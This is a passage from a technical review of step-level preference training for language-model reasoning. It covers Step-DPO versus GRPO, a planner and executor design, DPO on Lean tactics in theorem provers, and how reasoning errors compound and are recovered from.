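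A year earlier, the company had found the opposite on a smaller scale. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on two benchmarks when GRPO used step scores than when it used one score per answer. Both versions relied on a learned reward model, and the paper's main reinforcement learning run capped answers at 1,024 tokens. A model's exploitation of its scorer may matter more when training runs for thousands of updates and answers are much longer.

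*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) supports DeepSeek's later view. The study split reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and took step rewards from a language model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra also looked quite different from one for logical inference.

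However, reinforcement learning at DeepSeek's scale is expensive, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives this as a reason for interest in preference optimisation. Step pairs might also avoid some of DeepSeek's objections, since they don't require a process reward model.

### A planner that announces each step

Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, tested this idea. Their model alternates between two roles, planner and executor. The planner chooses one of twelve labels for the next step, such as "Calculation" or "Backtracking", and writes a subgoal of at most 30 words. The executor writes out the reasoning for that subgoal and ends with a marker. A separate model with half a billion parameters then summarises the step, so that the planner can choose the next subgoal without reading the full text.

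The executor is the base language model. The planner is the same model with an active LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds less than 2% to the model's size.

In one example, the task is to find the angle between the lines $2x = 3y = -z$ and $6x = -y = -4z$. The planner divides this into finding the direction of the first line, then the direction of the second, then the angle. The executor computes the directions as $(3, 2, -6)$ and $(2, -12, -3)$. Their dot product is $6 - 24 + 18 = 0$, so the angle is 90 degrees.

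To teach the model this format, Xiong and colleagues took about 80,000 solutions written by R1 and had DeepSeek-V3 divide them into steps by checking whether each pair of neighbouring paragraphs had the same subgoal. A correction that didn't change the subgoal stayed in the same step as the mistake.

This gives a workable definition of a step but doesn't make steps easier to check. In the example, the planner's next instruction is to verify the result. The executor writes that the lines never meet, then finds that both pass through the origin. It also calculates that the first line contains the point $(1, 3/2, -3)$, when the correct point is $(1, 2/3, -2)$, and never corrects this. A judge looking for the first wrong step might well stop here, although the model has already found the right answer and never uses the wrong point.

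### From chances of success to step pairs

Xiong and colleagues avoid judging correctness by asking how a step changes the model's chances. If $g(x)$ is the chance of success from the prefix $x$, the utility of a next step $y$ is

$$U(y) = \log g(x, y) - \log g(x).$$

This is the advantage from the earlier theorem, with success rates replaced by their logarithms. Suppose the model succeeds in three of eight rollouts from the prefix in the congruence problem, in six of eight after the correct fourth step, and in one of eight after the false sum. The correct step then has utility 0.69 and the false sum has utility −1.10. Since both steps follow the same prefix, the $\log g(x)$ terms cancel in the comparison, and the gap of 1.79 is $\log 6$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two steps' success rates.

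Estimating $g$ takes many rollouts, and a small model can generate them faster than the model in training. Xiong and colleagues correct for the difference between the two models with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Each rollout starts with a weight of 1. After each step, the method multiplies the weight by the probability that the model in training would have generated that step, divided by the probability that the small model would have. If the small model was twice as likely to generate it, this halves the weight. The method also multiplies the weight by a learned critic's estimate of success after the step, divided by the critic's estimate before it. A wrong final answer sets the weight to 0. The average weight over the rollouts is the estimate of $g$.

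In practice, this may be little more than counting successes. Over a complete rollout, the critic's ratios cancel except for its first and last estimates. Sequential Monte Carlo usually uses such ratios during generation to drop unpromising partial solutions and copy promising ones, but Xiong and colleagues don't describe doing this. They note that the final answer dominates the weight when the two models are similar. The critic also fits the design awkwardly, since a network that predicts success from a partial solution is close to the process reward model they wanted to avoid.

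A margin filter then removes unreliable pairs. It keeps a pair only if the utilities differ by more than 0.4, which means the chosen step must lead to success about 1.5 times as often as the rejected one. Because the filter compares ratios, it is strictest where the model does well. For example, it removes a pair with eight successes against six, but a pair with one success against none passes easily.

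This leaves a lot of noise on hard problems. If two steps both have a true success rate of 80%, plain counting with eight rollouts each would produce a pair about 14% of the time. If both rates are 10%, it would do so about 64% of the time. Such pairs are equally likely to favour either step, so they don't bias the model, but they waste training.

Lai and colleagues made their step pairs once, before training. The iterative version has four rounds of about 3,000 problems each, and the latest model writes the candidate steps for each round. Pairs of subgoals train only the planner, and pairs of worked steps train only the executor. The main text and the appendix differ on the batch size (32 or 256), the number of passes over the data (four or one), and the reference model (the latest model or the original fine-tuned one). The appendix also describes a store of up to 50,000 pairs, so pairs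 from earlier rounds may remain in use.

### Results under one data budget

Xiong and colleagues trained three models and compared their method with Step-DPO, GRPO and DPO on whole answers. These baselines had no planner but used the same problems and started from models fine-tuned on the same R1 solutions. The table gives average accuracy over 500 MATH problems, AIME 2024, the GPQA Diamond science questions and BoardGameQA-Hard, a set of 500 logic puzzles.

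| Model | DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) | GRPO (%) | Two-level method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO beat whole-answer DPO by 5.8 to 7.5 points, far more than the 0.8 to 1.6 points Lai and colleagues had found on MATH. The gap was widest on AIME, at 10 to 12.5 points. One would expect this if whole-answer pairs become less informative as solutions grow longer. In 100 wrong solutions the team checked by hand, the position of the first error varied widely, so an outcome label is little help in locating it.

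Two things may have inflated the margin. Step-DPO could draw pairs from several points in each solution, so it may have trained on more pairs than DPO even with the same number of problems. The description of the DPO baseline also doesn't mention the imitation term that had made whole-answer pairs competitive in Pang and colleagues' work.

Step-DPO and GRPO were practically tied, with average differences of less than one point in either direction. GRPO scored higher than Step-DPO on MATH for all three models, with the largest gap for Llama (86.5% against 82.4%). Step-DPO was slightly ahead on AIME and GPQA for the two larger models.

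The two-level method also beat the distilled models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples from R1, by an average of 6.2 to 7.5 points. Much of this lead comes from the logic puzzles, since Xiong and colleagues trained on other puzzles from the same collection. Without the puzzles, the lead shrinks to 2.2 to 3.0 points, which is still notable for a method that used a tenth as many solutions for fine-tuning.

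### Separating step pairs from the planner

An ablation on Llama-3.1-8B tested each half of the method with and without the other.

| Average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | Whole-answer DPO (%) | Step-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without planner | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| With planner | 55.3 | 66.1 |

Step pairs added 7.5 points without the planner and 10.8 with it. The planner added 3.7 points with whole-answer pairs and 7.0 with step pairs. Together they added 14.5 points, which is more than the sum of their separate gains, and step pairs account for at least half of that total. Fine-tuning the two-level model without any preference training gave only 42.2%.

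The planner matters more for the comparison with GRPO. Step-DPO on its own was 0.9 points behind GRPO with this model, so step pairs alone can't explain the two-level method's 6.1-point lead. Xiong and colleagues didn't train a two-level model with GRPO, which leaves open whether the planner would have helped just as much with outcome rewards.

Some of the planner's benefit may come from better training of the executor. In another ablation, the fully trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote its own subgoals with the planner switched off. Its average on MATH and AIME fell only from 58.7% to 55.7%, still above the 52.7% of the model trained with Step-DPO alone. The two-level models also learned from subgoals written by DeepSeek-V3, while the GRPO baseline's training text had these subgoals removed, so part of the design's advantage may come from a stronger model's extra help.

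### Several problems in one prompt

To test even longer reasoning, Xiong and colleagues put up to ten problems into one prompt and asked for all the answers. Accuracy fell as they added problems, but more slowly for the two-level models than for the baselines, with both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They published these results only as curves. None of the models had trained on such prompts.

The distilled R1 models tended to fall into loops. Even on a single problem, finding the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2, the distilled Llama model reaches the correct answer, 2220, early on and checks it, then continues for pages with lines such as "2220 is the minimal". A planner that has to name a new subgoal or declare the problem finished is a natural remedy. But the problems in a combined prompt don't depend on one another, so the test measures whether a model can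 keep working through a long text, not whether it can carry one long argument through without an error.

### Whether a small model can rank the steps

Another experiment checked the low-compute rollouts by building 100 step pairs for each number of rollouts tried and counting how often 16 rollouts per step from an 8-billion-parameter model favoured the same step. More rollouts made the estimates less variable, and the team judged eight to be enough when combined with the margin filter. In a related check, models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters predicted about equally well whether a prefix could still lead to the right answer.

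Both checks compare one model's rollouts with another's, so they can't reveal a correct step that both models struggle with. The small model was also much weaker on AIME and GPQA, so the team went back to using the model in training for those rollouts.

### What the GRPO baseline can show

Xiong and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are too sparse for long chains of thought, but their GRPO runs were too restricted to test this properly. They sampled four answers per problem, compared with DeepSeek's 16. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of four but only 19% of groups of 16.

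To save memory, they also cut off GRPO's responses at 4,096 tokens, while Step-DPO could use 8,192 and the final tests allowed 16,384. A correct 5,000-token solution would earn no reward if it was cut off before its final answer. GRPO may therefore have learned to keep its reasoning short, which is a handicap especially on AIME. Step-DPO also used many more sampled continuations per problem, because the team matched the methods by number of problems, not computing time.

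Small models may need long reinforcement learning runs before they improve. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the model's answers became repetitive as they grew longer. In a later run of about 10,000 updates, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version.

Given these restrictions, GRPO's tie with Step-DPO is a fairly good result for GRPO. The comparison shows that training on step pairs can match a modest GRPO run on four to eight GPUs, which is useful to researchers with limited hardware. It can't show how training on step pairs would compare with reinforcement learning at DeepSeek's scale.

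The missing two-level GRPO run would be feasible, because the same team has since trained a planner that way. In the current version of *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation* (2025), a planner writes several short plans, and the unmodified base model solves the problem once with each plan. GRPO treats the whole set of plans as one action and rewards it according to the resulting answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 42.9% to 45.8%. Each plan is at most 200 tokens, so GRPO spreads credit over little text even when the solutions are long.

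## Step preferences in formal theorem proving

The methods described so far have to use a judge, rollouts or a learned scorer to estimate whether a step is good. In formal theorem proving, software checks each step as soon as the model writes it. This makes step pairs easy to collect, but a step can pass the check without bringing the proof closer to completion.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a proof moves through a series of proof states. A proof state lists the open goals, which are the statements still to be proved, and the assumptions available for each. A tactic is a command that acts on a goal. Lean responds with a new proof state or an error message, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

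The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad amounts to showing that $21n+4$ and $14n+3$ have no common factor for any positive integer $n$. A prover from ByteDance, discussed below, proved this in three tactics. The initial state has one goal, $\gcd(21n+4,\,14n+3) = 1$.

1. The tactic `apply Nat.isCoprime_iff_coprime.mp` uses a library theorem to restate the goal as a claim that two integers are coprime.
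2. The tactic `simp`, given the definition of "coprime", turns this into a claim that integers $a$ and $b$ exist with $a(21n+4) + b(14n+3) = 1$.
3. The tactic `refine'` supplies $a = -2$ and $b = 3$. Lean's algebra tactic `ring` confirms that $-42n - 8 + 42n + 9 = 1$, and no goals remain.

If the model had mixed up the signs in the last step and supplied 2 and −3, the sum would have been −1 and Lean would have returned an error.

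Tactics are programs and can contain bugs, so Lean checks the finished proof with a small trusted core called the kernel, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*. They also point out that this check covers only the formal statement. If somebody translated the original problem incorrectly, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Valid tactics and useful tactics

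Lean removes two of DeepSeek's objections to step-level training, that steps are hard to define and hard to check. A tactic is a natural step, and Lean can check it without a human or model judge. A search also tries several tactics at the same proof state, so any two of them form a step pair with an identical prefix. In the example, the correct third tactic and the one with the wrong signs would form such a pair.

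Tactics still vary greatly in size. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a competition problem that its model solves with a single `simp`, while another prover's solution runs to more than 2,000 lines.

The larger difficulty is that Lean checks whether a tactic is valid, not whether it is useful. Suppose the goal is to prove that a certain number is even or odd. The tactic `left` changes the goal to proving the first alternative, that the number is even. Lean accepts the tactic even if the number is odd, in which case the new goal is false and cannot be proved. Other valid tactics leave the goal provable but make it longer or harder. A preference for valid tactics over invalid ones does not train the model to avoid either kind of mistake.

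### BFS-Prover and compiler errors

In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used Lean's error messages to build step pairs. Their system combines best-first search with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the current proof state and writes tactics.

The search keeps a queue of unexplored proof states. It takes the state with the highest score, has the model write a few tactics for it and runs them in Lean. Each valid tactic adds a new state to the queue, while an error ends that branch. The score of a state reached after $L$ tactics is

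$$\text{score}(s_L) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}},$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to tactic $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the search favours long paths. Compare a path of two tactics, each with a probability of 50%, with a path of six tactics at 70% each. With $\alpha = 0$, the scores are −1.39 and −2.14, so the search explores the short path first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become −0.98 and −0.87, and the long path comes first.

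The model learns from its own proofs through expert iteration, which alternates between searching for proofs and training on those it finds. The team started with about 900,000 formal statements without proofs. In each round, they first removed the theorems that the model could prove using only its most confident tactics, and left those proofs out of the training data. They then searched for proofs of the rest, sampling tactics more randomly. Each state-tactic pair on a successful path became an example for supervised fine-tuning. The average proof grew from 10.2 tactics in one early round to 16.7 in a later one.

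DPO can use the failed tactics that fine-tuning ignores. At each state on a successful path, the tactic that led to the proof becomes the chosen text, and a tactic that caused an error at the same state becomes the rejected one. BFS-Prover rejects only tactics that Lean could not run, which avoids a weakness of Self-Explore, where a correct step can be rejected because the model failed to continue from it. The BFS-Prover team used DPO in rounds that produced few new proofs, and once more after the tenth round of expert iteration.

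They tested the model with and without this last DPO stage on miniF2F, a set of formally stated problems mainly from high-school competitions. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems.

| Search passes per problem | Fine-tuning only (%) | Fine-tuning and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.58 | 64.98 |
| 2,048 | 70.38 | 70.83 |

DPO added 0.40 and 0.45 points, or about one problem in each case, while scores varied by three to four points between repeated runs. Xin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across search budgets, but the results for different budgets came from overlapping sets of runs, so they don't independently confirm it. More searching had a much larger effect, with each doubling of the number of passes adding about 1.2 points on average. The gain from DPO was about the same as the gain from roughly 30% more passes. The system's best score of 72.95%, a record at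 the time, came from pooling proofs found with three values of $\alpha$.

The DPO settings may partly explain the small gain. The team made one pass over the pairs with $\beta = 10$, while most of the methods above used values between 0.1 and 0.5. At $\beta = 10$, making the chosen tactic 10% more likely and the rejected one 10% less likely cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, so changing the model further can reduce the loss only slightly.

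Another likely reason is that invalid tactics do little harm in a search, because Lean rejects them immediately. A valid but useless tactic does more harm because it adds a state to the queue, which may produce many more useless states. BFS-Prover's pairs do not discourage such tactics.

### More valid tactics but fewer proofs

A month later, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* that training a model to write valid tactics can even reduce the number of proofs it finds. They started from ReProver, a model that looks up relevant library theorems before writing a tactic. Many of its failed proofs involved invalid tactics.

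For each state in a set of human-written proofs, the researchers had the model write eight tactics and checked them in Lean. They then paired valid tactics with invalid ones for DPO. The original model wrote all the tactics for offline training, while online training used a recent copy of the model, updated every 50 steps. The researchers also trained a model online with GRPO, using a reward based on the number of open goals. They tested the models on theorems from Lean's mathematical library, so the scores are not comparable with those on miniF2F.

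| Training | Valid tactics among the top eight (%) | Average tactic length (tokens) | Theorems proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 40.8 | 22 | 52.8 |
| DPO, offline | 35.7 | 116 | 31.3 |
| DPO, online | 44.8 | 27 | 50.9 |
| GRPO, online | 51.0 | 20 | 53.2 |

Online DPO raised the share of valid tactics by four points but lowered the share of theorems proved by two. Other ways of pairing valid with invalid tactics gave similar results. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that length and validity were correlated in the pairs, and that DPO therefore taught the model to write longer tactics that were not always useful. The offline DPO results fit this explanation well, since the model's tactics became about five times as long. Xie and colleagues' argument for online training would also apply here, since the original model rarely wrote such long tactics.

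The GRPO reward depends on $d$, the number of open goals before the tactic minus the number after it. An invalid tactic earns 0, and a valid one earns $2\ln(1 + e^{d/2})$. A tactic that closes one goal earns 1.95, one that leaves the number unchanged earns 1.39, and one that splits a goal in two earns 0.95.

This is a crude measure of progress. In the proof about common factors, the first two tactics leave the number of goals at one, so they would get no more reward than a pointless rewriting of the goal. Proof by induction would get even less, because it replaces one goal with a base case and an inductive step. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also rewards reducing the number of goals, but only in proofs that succeed.

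Rajaee and colleagues argue that GRPO suits this task better than DPO. But their experiment changes both the algorithm and the reward, so it can't separate their effects. Training GRPO on validity alone, or DPO on pairs ranked by the number of open goals, would have made the comparison clearer. GRPO's gain over ReProver was less than half a point, although the trained model found proofs in up to 20% less time. It failed more often on theorems that needed several tactics, which is unsurprising because the reward extends only one step ahead.

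### Pairs of proof states for a critic

In an earlier system, *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (October 2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues used preferences to learn which valid tactics are worth following up. They trained a separate critic model to score proof states, and the search used those scores to choose which state to explore next. They used ordinary fine-tuning for the model that wrote the tactics.

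They trained the critic on two kinds of pairs. In a path pair, both states lie on the same successful proof, and the one closer to the end is preferred. The proof about common factors passes through four states, including the final one with no goals, so it gives six path pairs. In a sibling pair, different tactics produced the two states from the same parent, and the state on the successful path is preferred to the one that did not lead to a proof. An invalid tactic produces no new state, so every sibling pair compares the results of two valid tactics.

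With 256 passes per problem, the prover solved 59.4% of the miniF2F test problems using best-first search alone. When the critic guided half of the passes, it solved 65.9%, or about 16 more problems. Proofs found with the critic during training were also longer, averaging 4.4 tactics compared with 1.7.

Some of the gain probably comes from combining two kinds of search, since each may find proofs that the other misses. BFS-Prover similarly gained about two points by pooling results for different values of $\alpha$. The ByteDance team argued that their system made a critic unnecessary, because it scored higher than a system that used one. But the two systems used different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't show what a critic would have added to BFS-Prover.

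### CuDIP scores tactics by later success

*CuDIP* (Shi, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to the tactic-writing model, using preference pairs based on the tactics' usefulness. For each proof state, the current model writes 32 candidate tactics. The system runs each one and makes ten attempts to finish the proof from the resulting state. A tactic's score is the share of those attempts that succeed, and two tactics form a pair if their scores differ by more than a set threshold.

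Scoring 2,000 states this way can take up to 640,000 attempts, so in each round Shi and colleagues scored only 2,000 states directly and trained a second language model to predict the scores for the rest.

CuDIP also uses a curriculum, training on easy examples before hard ones. It measures difficulty by the number of tactics left in a known proof from Lean's library. The first round uses states one tactic from the end, the second uses states two tactics from the end, and so on. Each round starts from the model produced by the previous one. In the proof about common factors, the model would first learn to supply $a$ and $b$, then to unfold the definition, and then to restate the original goal.

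After four rounds, all three tested models had improved on miniF2F. The scores are for a single search of up to five minutes per problem.

| Model | Fine-tuning only (%) | CuDIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.7 | 36.4 |

These gains of nine to eleven problems are much larger than BFS-Prover's, but the starting models were weaker and had learned only from human-written library proofs. BFS-Prover's DPO stage came after ten rounds of learning from the model's own proofs. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether imitating the tactics that succeeded in their searches would have worked as well as DPO.

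The ablations give little support to the scoring method. Mathstral reached 36.0% with the detailed scores and 35.6% without them, a difference of one problem. The evidence for the curriculum is somewhat stronger. Mathstral scored 36.4% when trained once on the combined data from all four rounds, five problems fewer than with separate rounds. However, separate rounds also let each new model write fresh tactics, so the order of difficulty may not explain the improvement. Training on the same material in random order over four rounds would have tested this.

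### Rejecting valid tactics that stall

BFS-Prover-V2, ByteDance's September 2025 successor to BFS-Prover, improved its model between rounds by supervised fine-tuning, and its published training set-up has no DPO stage. The team instead filtered out tactics to which the model assigned too high or too low a probability, and periodically retrained the model from scratch on cleaner proofs.

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, April 2026) brought back preference training to adapt the 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 to optimisation theory. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning on textbook proofs made the prover worse. The prover learned to write valid tactics in the style of the textbooks, but many of them did not help complete the proof.

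One of their examples is the inequality

$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0,$$

where all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are positive. A tempting tactic moves the $v_i$ into a sum of their own. That sum is clearly positive, but the one left behind may not be. If $u_i = v_i = 1$, each of its terms is −1. Li and colleagues say that the proof then becomes impossible. Strictly speaking, the tactic only rewrites the sum and a later one could undo it, but a prover that tries to show that both parts are nonnegative will fail.

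Li and colleagues label a tactic stagnant if it is valid but the search ran out of budget before completing a proof from it. Each preference pair contains a chosen tactic from a successful path and a rejected tactic from the same state, which can be either invalid or stagnant. Some stagnant tactics might lead to a proof with more searching, but Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to prefer the quickest route.

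They also tested a weighted loss that gives less influence to tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. It averages over a tactic's tokens instead of summing over them, so a tactic no longer counts for more just because it is long. The table gives results on 400 optimisation problems.

| Training | One pass (%) | 32 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, unchanged | 13.25 | 32.00 |
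| Expert iteration | 28.75 | 50.00 |
| Expert iteration and standard DPO | 31.00 | 52.00 |
| Expert iteration and DPO with stagnant tactics | 36.25 | 53.50 |
| Expert iteration and weighted DPO | 36.25 | 54.25 |
| Expert iteration and weighted DPO with stagnant tactics | 37.75 | 55.25 |

With a single pass, DPO with stagnant tactics solved 21 more problems than standard DPO, but with 32 passes it solved only six more. This makes sense if stagnant tactics mainly waste search effort, because wasted effort matters less with a larger budget. But the weighted loss achieved the same single-pass gain without stagnant tactics, and adding them solved only six more problems. The results support rejecting stagnant tactics, but changing the loss was at least as effective.

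Expert iteration contributed far more than any form of DPO. It raised the score with 32 passes by 18 points, and the best preference method added another 5.25. On miniF2F, the final model scored slightly higher than BFS-Prover-V2 with one pass each, but no higher with 32.

### Tactic rewards without pairs

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean's feedback on individual tactics without building preference pairs. Their models write a whole proof at once, and Lean then reports which tactics contain errors. Every tactic in a successful proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05. The faulty tactic gets −0.1, and so does every tactic after it, because they build on an invalid step.

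Training subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. This token is usually the tactic's name, such as `apply`, and so determines much of what follows.

If a quarter of the attempts at a theorem succeed, the GRPO advantage is −0.58 for every token of a failed proof. The total is $-0.58 - 0.05 - 0.25 = -0.88$ at the first token of a valid tactic before the error, and −0.93 at the first token of the faulty tactic. Training therefore pushes down the probability of the valid tactic's first token almost as hard as that of the faulty tactic's. Step pairs avoid this because their loss excludes the valid tactics before the fork.

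The next table gives miniF2F results for STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training of STP-Lean | miniF2F (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| GRPO on whole proofs | 57.9 |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8 |
| Both | 59.2 |

Tactic rewards added 1.3 points to GRPO's score, or about three problems. They added 0.4 points for a second prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Kim and Yun also tried giving the same penalty to valid and faulty tactics in failed proofs. STP-Lean then scored 58.7% with 64 attempts, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the original version. So the gain on miniF2F didn't clearly depend on Lean's distinction between valid and faulty tactics, although the distinction added about a point on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

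The placement of the reward mattered more. When Kim and Yun spread it over the whole tactic, moved it to the last token or added it to some of the less predictable tokens, scores with 64 attempts fell to between 57.1% and 57.8%, no better than GRPO alone. They did not compare their method with DPO on step pairs, so it is unclear which method makes better use of Lean's feedback.

### Beyond miniF2F

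The miniF2F scores from early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. By September 2025, BFS-Prover-V2 had reached 86.1% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 95.1% with a general-purpose model that broke each theorem into smaller goals. Its developers listed a rival, Seed-Prover, at 99.6%, all but one of the 244 problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compared four smaller open models and found 22 problems that none could solve, but it also describes the test as approaching saturation.

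Researchers have since tested provers on harder problems. By January 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a demanding university competition, at an average cost of about $68 per solved problem. Lean now has a public leaderboard for difficult formalisation problems, and anyone can submit new problems to it.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that some recent provers trained by reinforcement learning replace explicit search with the model's own reasoning. A prover that no longer tries several tactics at each state doesn't produce step pairs as a by-product, so its developers would have to generate the alternatives separately. Frontier models now prove famous open problems in Lean, but none of the studies discussed here shows whether the models' developers have reported training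 them on step preferences.

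## How errors spread along a chain and what step training changes

A common argument for step training is that small errors compound over a long solution. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$ and any error is fatal, a solution with $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.05$, the chance of success is 36% for 20 steps and 13% for 40. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops below one half. The limit is 13 steps at an error rate of 5% and 27 steps at 2.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the limit.

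The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Recovery is easy to add. If the model recovers from each error with probability $r$, only a share $1-r$ of its errors are fatal, and the chance of success becomes

$$(1-e(1-r))^n.$$

For the 20-step solution, recovering from half of all errors raises the chance of success from 36% to 60%, and so does halving the error rate without any recovery. Final accuracy therefore can't be used to distinguish the two improvements. Testing on longer problems doesn't distinguish them either, because the error rate $e$ and the recovery rate $r$ affect the result only through the product $e(1-r)$. Xiong and colleagues' test with up to ten problems in one prompt has the same limitation.

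A model that has only learned to make fewer mistakes may be no better at noticing mistakes that come from elsewhere, such as a faulty tool or a misleading document.

### Errors are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a simple task. The model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to short words. At every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each update relative to the previous total, so a wrong total did not automatically count against the next step.

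The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models performed better with a long history but not with a faulty one, and errors in the history reduced accuracy even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. They did not have this effect on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that the models' thinking from earlier turns was removed from the history.

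Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that a model that rarely makes errors can still fail to recover from one. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time, numbering each one. Over 20 runs it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, so $e$ was practically zero. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later, so $r$ was practically zero too.

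The same model also had to spot records it had already seen. Its error rate on that part of the task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats were further apart. A single value of $e$ would not describe either part of the task well.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors matter mainly at a few key points, such as logical connections and factual claims. They replace the single error rate with two:

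$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key. They did not measure these quantities themselves, and concentrating the errors does not by itself make long solutions safer. Suppose that all the risk in a 20-step solution lies in four hard steps, each with an error rate of 25%. The average error rate is still 5%, but the chance of success is 32%, slightly below the 36% for evenly spread errors. The advantage appears when the number of hard steps grows more slowly than the length of the solution. With 40 steps and five hard ones, the chance of success is 24%, while the original formula gives 13%. With still only four hard ones, it stays at 32%.

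This supports the idea of training on particular steps, since most steps may need no correction. It also means one cannot calculate a model's error rate from its final accuracy and the length of its solutions.

### Errors in the first step

Studies that change a step and let the model continue give more direct evidence. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first looked at errors that arose naturally. They sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 AIME problems and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They stopped the model after this step, made it answer, and labelled the step by whether the answer was correct. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong.

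The label is rough because a sound but unfinished first step can also lead to a wrong early answer. The researchers therefore planted the error themselves in a second experiment. They took the model's own summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and inserted the rest as the first step of a new attempt. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

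| Model | Correct first step (%) | Altered first step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

The drop is large, but the inserted text is unlike an ordinary first step because it contains nearly a whole solution. The correct version therefore gives the model a lot of help, and the altered version presents a wrong result as almost settled. The experiment also changes only the first step, so it can't show whether an error there does more harm than the same error later.

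The team's benchmark, LaBoR, uses more natural errors. It pairs 53 competition problems with flawed first steps written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The team kept only steps from which neither that model nor a related 14-billion-parameter model reached the right answer. Even so, starting from these steps instead of the bare problem lowered the scores of most of the other models by only 3.7 to 11.4 points, or about two to six problems, and did not lower Qwen3-235B-A22B's score.

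Two of the tested models, Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS, were made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both were considerably more accurate than the original when given only the problem, but a flawed first step lowered their accuracy by about 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. The sample is small and the comparison doesn't test training on step pairs, but it shows how training could improve final answers without making a model better at recovering from errors.

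### Early and late errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared errors at different positions in the chain. They used questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), keeping those that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The alterations included changed numbers, reversed conclusions and confident statements of a wrong answer.

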